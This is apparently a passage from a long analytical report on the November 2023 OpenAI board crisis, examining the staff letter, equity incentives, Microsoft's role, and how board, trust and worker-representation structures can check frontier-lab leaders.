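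If the staff had dispersed, directors who thought as Toner did might have concluded that they had at least kept a leader they distrusted away from the technology. Microsoft's offer made that outcome unlikely, because Altman would lead much the same team at Microsoft, where the nonprofit board would have no authority. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, similarly told the Associated Press that Monday that removing Altman might not slow commercialisation but "simply shift it out of OpenAI". Toner did not set out this reasoning in such detail in her testimony, but it would explain why directors who could tolerate the end of OpenAI gave way. By settling, they at least kept the work under a nonprofit board and had some say in who would sit on it.

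### The merger talks with Anthropic

According to Sutskever's deposition, the board briefly considered another option before giving way, a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He placed the discussions between the two companies on Saturday 18 November, or Sunday at the latest, and did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call. They then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had both left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020. Anthropic expressed "excitement", a word Drew quoted in a report on the deposition, but also raised practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know what these were. The talks ended almost immediately.

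Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as "a lot more supportive". Toner was less enthusiastic in her own testimony. She said the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and that she thought the merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

The merger with Anthropic would have dealt with the board's greatest weakness, its lack of anyone to run OpenAI if the existing staff refused. Anthropic had experienced managers and researchers who could train frontier models, and some of them had worked at OpenAI. With their help the board might have survived many resignations, though putting the staff under a competitor's leaders might also have provoked more. Once the talks failed, the board had Shear, a capable outsider but one who brought no research team.

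### Why nobody spoke up for the dismissal

The directors do not seem to have expected resistance. Sutskever testified that he had thought employees would not "feel strongly either way". The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to that summary, the directors thought the dismissal would ease the company's management problems and did not anticipate that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or warning to important stakeholders. The board that commissioned the review had replaced most of the people under examination, but the review's account of what the directors expected agrees with Sutskever's testimony.

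The board spent very little time planning for what would happen after the vote, even though Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several departures. Yet he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

The directors also had trouble explaining themselves. The case against Altman rested in part on a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written for the independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people named in the memo because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He later said he had learned how important first-hand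 knowledge is.

The board could not easily publish this material during the crisis, because doing so would have exposed Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, and Sutskever, who changed sides on Monday. Much of it was also second-hand, and Altman could have contested it. Whatever the directors' reasons, their silence weakened the board's position. Nadella could not get a straight answer from them and concluded that jealousy or miscommunication might be to blame. "It's sort of 'amateur city' as far as I'm concerned," he testified. Shear denied that the cause was a specific disagreement about safety, which removed the explanation most likely to win the board sympathy from safety researchers.

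Murati and Toner disagree about who was at fault. Murati testified that Altman had created chaos and told different people opposite things, but she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that the company would fall apart. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her testimony that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk". According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she also said that the directors had not followed a process that anyone could trust.

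Toner replied that Murati could have supplied much of the missing trust. Murati's complaints had been a significant factor in the decision, but she "seemed totally uninterested" in telling the staff so. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realise that "she was the wind".

The texts give some support to both. On Sunday night Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why Altman could not be chief executive. Within hours Murati was the first to sign a letter accusing the directors of providing no evidence. The directors may well have listed reasons without producing supporting documents. But if Murati's text is accurate, the interim chief executive had heard far more of the board's case than the hundreds of people who signed afterwards.

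### How much each pressure mattered

Investors, led by Thrive Capital, pushed hard for Altman's return. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit, and some venture capitalists explored legal action to force the board to reverse its decision. Investors had little formal power, because OpenAI's nonprofit structure gave them no say over who sat on the board. A lawsuit might not have succeeded either, since WilmerHale later found that the board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman. Investors had also pressed the board all weekend, and it had appointed Shear instead of reinstating Altman. Their support did, however, mean that Altman would have money wherever the staff ended up.

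Microsoft is harder to classify because it was an investor in OpenAI, the supplier of its computers and the prospective employer of its staff. It had no more votes than the other investors, but Nadella had a say in the settlement and acknowledged vetoing some proposed directors and approving others. An ordinary shareholder could not have expected such influence. It most likely came from the offer of jobs and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power.

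The executives' opposition came before the letter and probably led the directors to negotiate, but it did not make them resign. The directors were still firm on Sunday night, even though Murati had refused to sign their statement and other executives had predicted that the company would be destroyed. Executives alone could threaten to leave and damage the company, but the board had a replacement chief executive ready and could hope to find more managers.

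The letter and Microsoft's offer arrived within a day of each other, so their timing doesn't show which mattered more. Either would have put less pressure on the board alone. Without the offer, the staff would have been threatening to disperse, with no certainty that all of them would find work. If they hadn't signed the letter, Microsoft would have gained Altman, Brockman and a few close colleagues, and OpenAI might have carried on under Shear. Toner's testimony supports this view, because she described Microsoft as making the employees' threat believable rather than as defeating the board separately.

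The letter also mattered because Sutskever signed it. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides, and when Scott asked on Monday morning whether the board would really resign this time, Murati cited Sutskever's signature as the reason to think so. The other three directors still held a majority of the four seats, but none of them worked at OpenAI, and the company's chief scientist was now asking them to resign.

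Even then the board held out for another day. The employees had a rich company ready to hire all of them, investors on their side and executives who helped plan the threat. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says Altman returned five days later "after employees protested", which is accurate about the order of events but leaves out this help.

A fuller explanation from the board might have changed the result, though it is impossible to know by how much. Some employees would surely have wanted Altman back anyway. But in Granovetter's model, a letter can stall if a few early signatories hold back, even when nearly everyone would eventually have signed. If the staff had known on Friday that Murati's complaints were part of the case against Altman, her name at the top of the letter would have been harder to explain and perhaps less persuasive to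 employees deciding whether to sign.

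## Did the pending share sale drive the staff letter?

OpenAI's employees were weeks away from selling equity at three times the company's April valuation when the board dismissed Altman. His removal put the sale in doubt, which gave most of the letter's signers a financial reason to want him back. Many felt loyal to him, resented the board's unexplained decision or feared that the company would collapse, and these were also reasons to sign.

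### How the sale came to depend on Altman

The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, up from about $28 billion in April, according to CNBC (2023). Most of the equity for sale belonged to employees. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the purchase could reach $1 billion, and possibly more. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's firm, had committed about $100 million of this before the dismissal.

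The offer was in its final stages, but the investors had not yet paid. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put its purchase on hold and suggested it would complete the deal only if Altman returned. The Information reported that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. That night the sale appeared safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. Then the board appointed Shear. On Monday Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. After Tuesday's settlement the deal was back on track at the same valuation, and one of CNBC's sources said the investors had extended it to 5 January.

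Thrive had a commercial reason for its condition, since a company that has lost its chief executive and may lose its researchers is worth less. But the condition also gave employees a reason to fight for the result Thrive wanted. OpenAI's investors had no vote on who sat on the board, so they needed someone else to put pressure on it. Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff's petition, but did not name the firm or say how much it had contributed. If this is right, investors helped write the threat to quit, which only employees could make.

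### What the employees owned

OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, which gave them a claim on the company's future profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, so the units gave employees no formal say in who ran it.

Other claims on the same profits were large. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers that described the terms Microsoft agreed to in 2023. Microsoft would receive 49% of the profits and the nonprofit 2% until outside investors had collected their returns, which totaled $261 billion according to the filing. Employees and the other investors would presumably share the rest. A unit might therefore pay nothing for many years, and in the meantime it was worth whatever an investor would pay for it. Investors were betting on profits that a particular group of people might one day make, so the price could fall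 sharply if those people left.

Employees with vested units could take part in the sale, as could existing investors. Some former employees also planned to sell, which suggests that resigning alone did not stop people from selling units they already owned. The greater danger to sellers was that so many employees would leave that nobody would want to buy the units.

The amounts varied widely. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, put key employees' units at $10 million or more each. A typical employee had a base salary of at least $300,000 and an equity package worth $2 million over four years, according to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, a summary of a December 2023 Business Insider report.

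### One employee's sums

Suppose an employee has vested units worth $2 million at the tender price and can sell a quarter of them in the sale. If OpenAI carries on without Altman, the sale fails and the units fall back to the April valuation, at which they are worth 28/86 of $2 million, or about $650,000. If most of the staff move to Microsoft, the old units become worthless, and Microsoft replaces some, all or none of them with its own stock. The table leaves out salaries, taxes and unvested units.

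| Outcome | Cash within weeks | Equity still held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the sale goes ahead | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| OpenAI survives without Altman | None | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Move to Microsoft, which replaces all the units | None | $2 million | $2 million |
| Move to Microsoft, which replaces half | None | $1 million | $1 million |
| Move to Microsoft, which replaces none | None | None | None |

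The employee does best if Altman returns. Microsoft can match the total by replacing every unit, but the employee would probably have to wait for the money. Patel and Nishball guessed that the replacement stock would vest over several years. If so, the employee would have to earn again the equity he or she already owned.

An employee would earn more by moving to Microsoft than by staying at OpenAI without Altman only if Microsoft replaced at least about a third of the employee's units. That threshold would rise to half if OpenAI's units kept half their value, and if they became worthless, any replacement would be an improvement. Departures would lower the units' value, so an employee who expected colleagues to leave would have more reason to go with them.

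The employee can also gain from a threat without intending to carry it out. Suppose Altman will stay away unless the staff threaten to leave, and their threat has a 60% chance of bringing him back. Employees who would stay at OpenAI if the threat failed can expect 60% of $2 million plus 40% of $650,000, or $1.46 million. Those who would go to Microsoft, and who think it would replace half their units, can expect $1.6 million. Without a threat, both groups have $650,000. Employees who were bluffing therefore had nearly as strong a financial reason to support the letter as those who meant it.

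### What matching their equity would have cost Microsoft

Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had expected to spend nearly $25 billion to hire Altman, his leadership team and many of the staff and match their salaries, stock and equity expectations, The American Bazaar reported. That is almost twice the $13 billion Microsoft had pledged to OpenAI.

Accounts differ on who produced the figure. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, attributes the calculation to Microsoft and reports that Nadella confirmed it in a deposition. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) attributes it to one of the co-founders. But text messages from the lawsuit show that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella during the crisis that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion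 with Sutskever's vested units included. *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026) also describes this exchange. The texts are the best evidence of the figure's origin, since they were written at the time and Lightcap was well placed to know what the staff held. Microsoft may have checked the figure or adopted it unchecked.

The $25 billion estimate seems to have valued employees' units at close to the tender price. Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, compares it with an earlier valuation of the whole company at $29 billion, but that would have left almost nothing for Microsoft and the other investors. At the tender's $86 billion valuation, $25 billion is a more plausible 29% of the company. Microsoft was therefore considering paying employees roughly what their units had been worth before the dismissal, which nobody else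 was likely to do.

Lightcap thought the staff's equity would cost $25 billion, an average of about $32 million for each of 770 employees. The average is misleading because a few founders and early employees held much more than everyone else. In the tender offer, investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of equity, or about 4% of the $25 billion. Some employees could have sold a larger fraction, like the quarter assumed above, if the biggest holders sold little. But for the staff as a whole, the cash they expected within weeks was small compared with the equity they would still own afterwards, so even an employee who had no plans to sell had a reason to protect the $86 billion valuation.

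Most employees signed before Microsoft had publicly promised to match their pay. Kevin Scott made that promise the day after Lightcap's texts, according to a report by The Information that Siegler quotes. The board reinstated Altman later that night, so the promise came on Tuesday, by which time 747 people had signed. In the letter, employees mentioned only an assurance of positions at Microsoft. They may have heard more in private, but Business Insider's sources described a verbal agreement that was not legally binding, and one of them doubted that Microsoft would pay employees for their lost equity.

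### Would they have gone to Microsoft?

Several current and former OpenAI employees told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft had been a bluff. One current employee said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft and called it the slowest of the major companies. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), a summary of the report, adds that staff saw Microsoft as bureaucratic and worried about losing money. They might not have been very welcome there either, since Microsoft had laid off more than 10,000 people and frozen salaries that year, and hundreds of its employees were reportedly furious that it would match OpenAI's pay.

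These accounts make it doubtful that all 747 would have left. But they do not support the claim in Sohail's title that most employees were unwilling, because the sources were a handful of anonymous people speaking after they had won. By December, they risked nothing by calling the letter a bluff, and doing so may have been more comfortable than admitting they had been ready to abandon the company. An employee can also dislike a prospective employer and still take the job if the alternative is worse.

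Patel and Nishball, writing on the Monday of the crisis, had no doubt that hundreds of technical staff would move. They argued that Altman's team would lose more than a year by founding a start-up, chiefly because it would struggle to get enough computing power. Microsoft had the computers and the legal right to use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Even if the team could not use OpenAI's data and code, they expected a delay of only four to six months at Microsoft. They were wrong to describe the departure as already under way, but they identified a reason for researchers to choose Microsoft whether or not they liked the company.

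In the deposition that GeekWire describes, Nadella said the worst outcome would have been for all the staff to leave and join Microsoft's competitors. An employee who was bluffing about Microsoft might therefore still have been serious about leaving OpenAI. That weekend Scott told colleagues in an email that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to pledge loyalty and say they would resign. Toner's testimony made clear that it mattered to the board whether employees would go to Microsoft or elsewhere, but employees could sign the letter on Monday and decide that later.

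### How money compares with the other motives

Some of the evidence for loyalty predates the letter. On Saturday night most employees publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman, many by posting hearts, in what Patel and Nishball called "the night of a hundred hearts". But posting a heart was easy, and people who wanted the sale to go ahead also had reason to do it. The researchers who resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had made any offer, are better evidence of loyalty. There is also evidence of a financial motive. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars and equity were at stake. No one has stated this motive more directly, though the statement comes from one unnamed person.

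Even employees with no shares to sell had reason to be angry at the board. It had dismissed the chief executive without explanation and named two interim replacements in three days, so they could reasonably have concluded that these directors should not be running the company. The letter accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee it.

Sutskever is the clearest case of someone who feared the company would collapse. He testified at trial that he switched to supporting Altman's return because the instability threatened to destroy OpenAI, and he called the decision "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). His vested units were worth about $4 billion, which Heath thinks probably made him the largest individual shareholder. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had been concerned about losing his equity that Saturday, he said no.

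Sutskever may have misjudged his own motives, and he had an obvious reason to play this one down. But his behaviour partly supports his answer. He voted to dismiss Altman while the sale was pending, risking more of his own money than almost any other employee could have. He may not have realised how much, since he did not expect the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal. Even so, someone trying above all to protect a $4 billion stake would probably have waited until the sale had closed.

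For most employees, fear for the company and fear for their money were hard to separate. If OpenAI collapsed, they would lose their units, their colleagues and their work. Someone who signed "to save the company" may have been thinking of all three without deciding which mattered most.

Unlike the share sale, peer pressure could persuade people to sign even if they did not care about the outcome. Colleagues called and messaged some hesitant employees, imploring them to sign, and some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to do so. The sale is a poor explanation for why individuals signed, because one more name on a letter with hundreds of signatures barely changed Altman's chances of returning, and employees who did not sign would have benefited from the sale just as much. An employee who cared only about the money could have left the signing to others. The sale gave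 the staff a common interest in the letter's success, but an individual's decision to sign probably depended more on what colleagues would think and on how little risk signing carried by then.

The signatures don't show how many people signed for each reason. If half the staff had signed, it might have been possible to check whether people with more vested equity were likelier to sign. Only about 23 people held out, which is too few for a useful comparison, and none of Business Insider's sources is identified as one of them. OpenAI was growing quickly and almost certainly had more than 23 recent hires with no vested units to sell, so at least some signatories could not have been after cash from the sale. But they did have unvested units or the prospect of receiving some, and those would also lose value if the company fell apart.

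The timing is just as ambiguous. The sale looked safe on Saturday night, its prospects collapsed when the board chose Shear on Sunday, and the letter went out on Monday. That sequence fits employees protecting their payout. But Shear's appointment also ended hopes of Altman's return, removed Murati and convinced many people that the board would not listen, so it would have provoked a letter from loyal or angry employees too. Thrive could have separated these motives by promising to buy shares at the $86 billion valuation no matter who ran OpenAI. Employees who still threatened to leave would then have been risking their payout.

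## Which leaders did the staff revolt discipline?

The revolt of November 2023 disciplined OpenAI's board rather than its chief executive, Sam Altman. It brought Altman back and forced out most of the directors who were supposed to oversee him. On the most favourable reading, employees corrected an inexperienced board that had made a serious decision badly. A less favourable reading is that they disabled the only body that could dismiss him. Real control may also have lain with neither staff nor directors, but with whichever company could employ the staff and supply their computers.

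### Did staff correct an inexperienced board?

There is good evidence that the board acted badly. Sutskever admitted that the process was rushed, and the directors had not heard Altman's side. WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to dismiss him, but agreed that the board had been within its rights to do so. The firm also concluded that the directors had accurately described their reasons when they announced that he was not consistently candid. Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). Outsiders have only the summary of the firm's findings, so they cannot see what the lawyers learned about Altman's candour.

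Employees knew much less than WilmerHale did. They had reason to doubt the board's competence but could not tell whether it was right about Altman. They demanded both the directors' resignations and Altman's return, but a bad process justifies only the resignations. The usual remedy for a decision made without a proper inquiry is to hold one, and Shear had promised a report within 30 days. Employees could reasonably have feared that OpenAI would not last that long, which was a reason to want Altman back quickly but not evidence that the directors had misjudged him.

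### Did they disable the check on Altman?

In 2023 only the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the board's concerns included "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". If she was right, employees removed the directors responsible for overseeing Altman in order to restore a chief executive who had resisted that oversight.

WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is only partly reassuring, because outside directors depend on a company's chief executive for much of what they know, and they cannot judge its safety decisions if the chief executive misleads them.

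The board kept its legal power to dismiss Altman, but different people now held it. Nadella, who had vetoed some board candidates and approved others, testified that he "proposed mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety", as Luciano-Adams reports. Three new directors joined the board when Altman rejoined it in March 2024: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. They had the experience of large organisations that the old board arguably lacked, but none came from AI safety.

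The 2025 restructuring made some of the board's powers more explicit. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. On other matters, however, the nonprofit gave up control over management and kept mainly the power to appoint and remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls this a significant downgrade, though much better than OpenAI's original proposal.

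It is less clear whether these directors would confront Altman. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, notes that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board and its safety committee in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The assessment also objects that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. Ellen Aprill, who studies tax law and nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that she thought the 2025 settlement was stronger than earlier proposals. But she said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

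The board seems to have kept some power after the revolt. Not For Private Gain reports Kolter's testimony that nobody pushed back when the safety committee delayed models. But a delay does not force employees to choose between the board and Altman. OpenAI's directors have not publicly attempted anything that would since 2023, so nobody knows whether they could now dismiss Altman and keep the staff.

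### Was Microsoft really in control?

Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, told reporters that Microsoft was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed its successors. Both can be true, since the old directors approved a list that Nadella had helped to shape.

Microsoft had what the staff needed to carry on together, including computing power and rights to OpenAI's technology. But it presumably did not control OpenAI, since it did not learn of the dismissal in time to prevent it and then spent four days trying to get it reversed. Microsoft also did not want the staff to move there, even though it was making the move possible. Nadella thought the move would be very bad for both companies, and it might have cost Microsoft $25 billion.

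Microsoft and the staff needed each other to defeat the board. Microsoft's offer put pressure on the board only because employees wanted to follow Altman. If they had been content to work for Shear, hardly anyone would have joined the company Microsoft was preparing.

Collective exit is therefore a selective check. Employees who want to overrule a board or chief executive need another company that can afford to hire them and is willing to do so for that cause. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff because it wanted OpenAI's products to keep coming. Researchers who threatened to leave because a lab was releasing models too fast might find it harder to get such an offer, since few companies would spend billions of dollars to help them release models more slowly.

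### Could OpenAI's destruction have served its mission?

When OpenAI's executives objected that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly. She had a point, because the mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not that OpenAI survives. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. By making that promise, it accepts that continuing its own work could, in some circumstances, harm its mission. The executives' objection therefore holds only if whoever took over the work would do it worse. That was plausible in November 2023, because the likeliest successor was a division of Microsoft outside the nonprofit's control.

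Sutskever did not think the circumstances were extreme enough for Toner to be right. When he wrote his memo about Altman, he thought firing him was appropriate, but he later signed the staff letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Someone who wants to remove a chief executive without destroying the company has to give way once enough employees threaten to leave.

The disagreement turns largely on where the employees would go. Suppose directors rate how well a company serves its mission at 60 out of 100 under the present chief executive, and at 100 under a successor who keeps all the staff. If everyone left and scattered, they would rate the result at 70, because dangerous technology would arrive more slowly. Dismissal would then be worthwhile even if it destroyed the company. But suppose those who leave would follow the chief executive to a company with no such board, and the directors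 would rate the result at only 20 if everyone went. If q is the share of staff who leave, and the rating changes in proportion, the value of dismissal is

100(1 − q) + 20q

This is greater than 60 only if fewer than half of the staff leave. If 97% leave, it is about 22. Toner's remark is defensible if fewer than half leave but wrong if 97% do, and Microsoft's offer moved the board from roughly the first situation to roughly the second.

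The remark also affected the contest, whether or not Toner meant it to. If employees believe that directors would accept the destruction of the company, they should find it harder to threaten the board with that outcome. But the staff quoted the remark against the directors in their letter, and it gave hesitant employees reason to think that the board would not protect their work or their equity.

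### Why a trust would face the same limit

A board that appoints a new chief executive cannot make employees work for that person. The successor at a frontier lab inherits the computers, contracts and existing models, but the people who know how to improve those models might have left. In practice, directors can safely dismiss a leader only if most of the important staff would not follow that leader out. This may especially restrict safety-minded directors, because they are likely to intervene when they think a lab is moving too fast, which may be when employees are proudest of their work and their equity is rising fastest.

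No one yet knows how Anthropic's staff would react if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust tried to replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders control the election of the other three, as Stokel-Walker explains. Trustees who wanted to replace Amodei would have to persuade the directors they had elected, and shortly before the company's listing one of those four seats was vacant. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), the chief executive broke ties. The trust's three directors therefore could not outvote the other three until the trust filled the seat.

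Even with all four seats filled, the trustees would need employees to accept the result. Many of Anthropic's staff presumably joined because they trusted its founders to take the risks of AI seriously, and probably few know the trustees as well. The founders could also leave together and invite colleagues to join them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", but their character would not help much if the researchers left.

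Employees might instead side with the trust, particularly in a dispute about safety. OpenAI's directors never made a case to their staff on safety grounds in 2023. Trustees would have a much better chance of keeping researchers if they could quickly share evidence that a chief executive had concealed a dangerous test result, especially if they had a successor whom the researchers respected. It would also help if employees already understood the trustees' powers, but the trust agreement is not public.

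The power to delay a model may be easier to use than the power to remove a chief executive, because employees can accept a delay without abandoning their leader. OpenAI's safety committee can delay a release, but under the company's framework Altman or someone he designates ultimately decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in if it disagrees. Anthropic's position is less clear. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the company to defer to its board on such questions.

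### Would a staff seat on the board help?

Directors might avoid some of these confrontations if they knew beforehand what employees would accept. The Brookings commentary suggests that researchers press for an elected representative on the board and for works councils, through which employees advise managers or negotiate with them.

In Germany, workers elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half at larger ones, where shareholders can still break a tie. The supervisory board appoints, monitors and dismisses the executives. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) measures the effect of these seats by comparing companies incorporated up to two years before a legal reform in August 1994 with those incorporated up to two years after it. Before the reform, stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the seats even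 if they were small. The reform exempted new corporations unless they grew past 500 employees, but older ones had to keep their worker directors.

If workers had used their seats to enrich themselves, the older companies, which had worker directors, should have paid more and, according to an influential theory, attracted less investment. Jäger and colleagues estimated that wages at these companies were 0.4% to 2.3% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and they could rule out one above 4%. These companies had, if anything, more capital, and their output per worker was 2% to 8% higher. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) report in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* that Finland introduced worker representation in companies with at least 150 employees in 1991, with small gains in wages and larger ones in productivity. They think one reason the effects are modest is that shareholders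 can nearly always outvote the workers' representatives.

These results are evidence against the fear that worker directors ruin companies, but they do not show whether such directors make companies more cautious or change who runs them. At OpenAI in 2023, a single staff director could not have prevented Altman's dismissal, because the four directors who voted for it would still have been a majority of seven. A staff director might have warned the four that employees would revolt, but they might well have kept that person out of their discussions. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors because he feared that Altman, if he learned of these discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". A staff director might also have misjudged how employees would react. Sutskever worked at the company and did not expect his colleagues to feel strongly.

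A works council could hear from more people, but German councils share decisions on working conditions such as hours, leave, monitoring and dismissals, not on products. Such a council at Meta could have contested the recording of employees' keystrokes, but at a frontier lab it would need a wider remit to have a say over the release of a model. In Finland, companies and workers negotiate the form of representation, which usually involves sharing information rather than transferring power. Jäger and Schoefer associate such arrangements with higher productivity and more stable employment. OpenAI's board set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024. This may help someone report misconduct, but directors will not learn from it whether hundreds of people would follow the chief executive out of the company.

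The German evidence is harder to apply to frontier labs because their staff hold equity. The economists looked for signs of self-interest in wages, but lab staff may gain far more from a higher share price than from a pay rise. A director they elect might therefore push for faster releases or resist anything that could delay a stock market listing.

Staff who own shares may also be able to vote directly on removing directors. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors of OpenAI's business, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring took effect, the nonprofit held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, the removal needs about 90% of the remaining votes. Employees and other investors can reach that only with Microsoft's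 support. All three groups wanted Altman back in 2023, when none of them could vote on who sat on the board.

When German employees elect worker directors, each has one vote regardless of shareholding, so a founder with a $4 billion stake would have the same say as a new recruit. The ballot is secret, and managers take part only in the largest companies. In such a ballot, an employee who felt pressure to sign the 2023 letter could have voted the other way without colleagues or executives finding out.

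## Do unvested equity and retention pay weaken the check?

Unvested equity and retention pay weaken the check, most of all for employees who would leave frontier AI, because a rival lab can replace most of what a researcher forfeits but a charity or government department cannot. In other industries, unvested pay has mostly delayed ordinary employees' departures rather than prevented them, though a delay of a few months may be long enough for a disputed decision to take effect.

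### What it costs to leave

The researcher in the earlier example was granted $4 million in equity, vesting in equal monthly installments over four years. This amount is realistic, since Fortune (2026) reports that research scientists at a start-up in its fourth main funding round can receive grants of $2 million to $4 million.

A researcher who resigns after 18 months forfeits $2.5 million at the original share price, or $7.5 million if the price has tripled. The larger sum is nearly twice what the lab originally promised for all four years. The researcher keeps the vested shares, which are worth $4.5 million at the higher price.

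Tripling is also plausible. Anthropic's tender offer in early 2026 valued the company at $350 billion. MarketWatch reports that it had about 13.4 billion shares in November, so the offering price of $83 valued it at about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic had issued new shares in between, so the value of each existing share rose by a somewhat smaller percentage than the company's valuation.

Now suppose the lab tries to keep the researcher by adding a $3 million cash retention grant, payable only if the researcher is still there in two years. Leaving today would forfeit $10.5 million. If the share price stays level, that sum falls by $250,000 a month as shares vest, and by a further $3 million when the lab pays the grant. A researcher who has already decided to leave has an obvious reason to wait until then.

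A rival can offset the loss with a make-whole grant. If the grant replaces 80% of the $10.5 million, the researcher gives up only $2.1 million. The new grant will usually vest over several years too, so the researcher would again forfeit unvested equity by leaving the rival before it vests.

The table shows what resigning after 18 months costs in each case, leaving out taxes and differences in salary.

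| Situation at the old lab | Cost of joining a rival that replaces 80% | Cost of leaving for a nonprofit, government or no job |
|---|---|---|
| Share price unchanged | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Share price triples | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Share price triples and the lab adds a retention grant | $2.1 million | $10.5 million |

### Whom forfeiture deters

Two hypothetical researchers have identical grants, and each would give up $3 million to avoid working for a company that released a particular model. One would leave for a rival lab and the other for a nonprofit. At the original share price, both would resign over the release. After the price has tripled and their employer has added a retention grant, the researcher with the rival's offer would still resign, but the other would stay. Both object as strongly as before, but the leadership now risks losing only one of them. Lower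 pay at the nonprofit would widen the gap between what the two would lose by leaving.

Forfeiture does more to discourage resignations by researchers who object to anyone building frontier AI now than by those who object only to how their own lab does it, so leaders face less pressure from the first kind of objection. A researcher who thinks their lab is careless can move to one that seems more careful and could replace the forfeited money. A researcher who thinks it is too early for anyone to build such systems has no employer to go to that could replace it.

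Retention pay can also be cheap for the lab. In the earlier example, a delay would have cost $500 million and the lab stood to lose ten researchers. Giving each of them a $3 million retention grant would cost $30 million. The grants would do little to keep researchers with generous offers from a rival, because they would raise each one's cost of leaving by only $600,000, but they might well keep the others.

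Retention pay also makes poaching more expensive. For each extra $1 million a researcher would forfeit by leaving, a rival that wants to replace 80% of the loss must offer another $800,000. Meta or Google can afford that, but a new company founded to develop AI more cautiously may be unable to, unless its own shares look very promising.

Unvested equity and retention pay also strengthen the check in one way, since outsiders can hardly say that someone who gives up $10 million to join a nonprofit left for money.

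### Forfeiture and an interest in the share price

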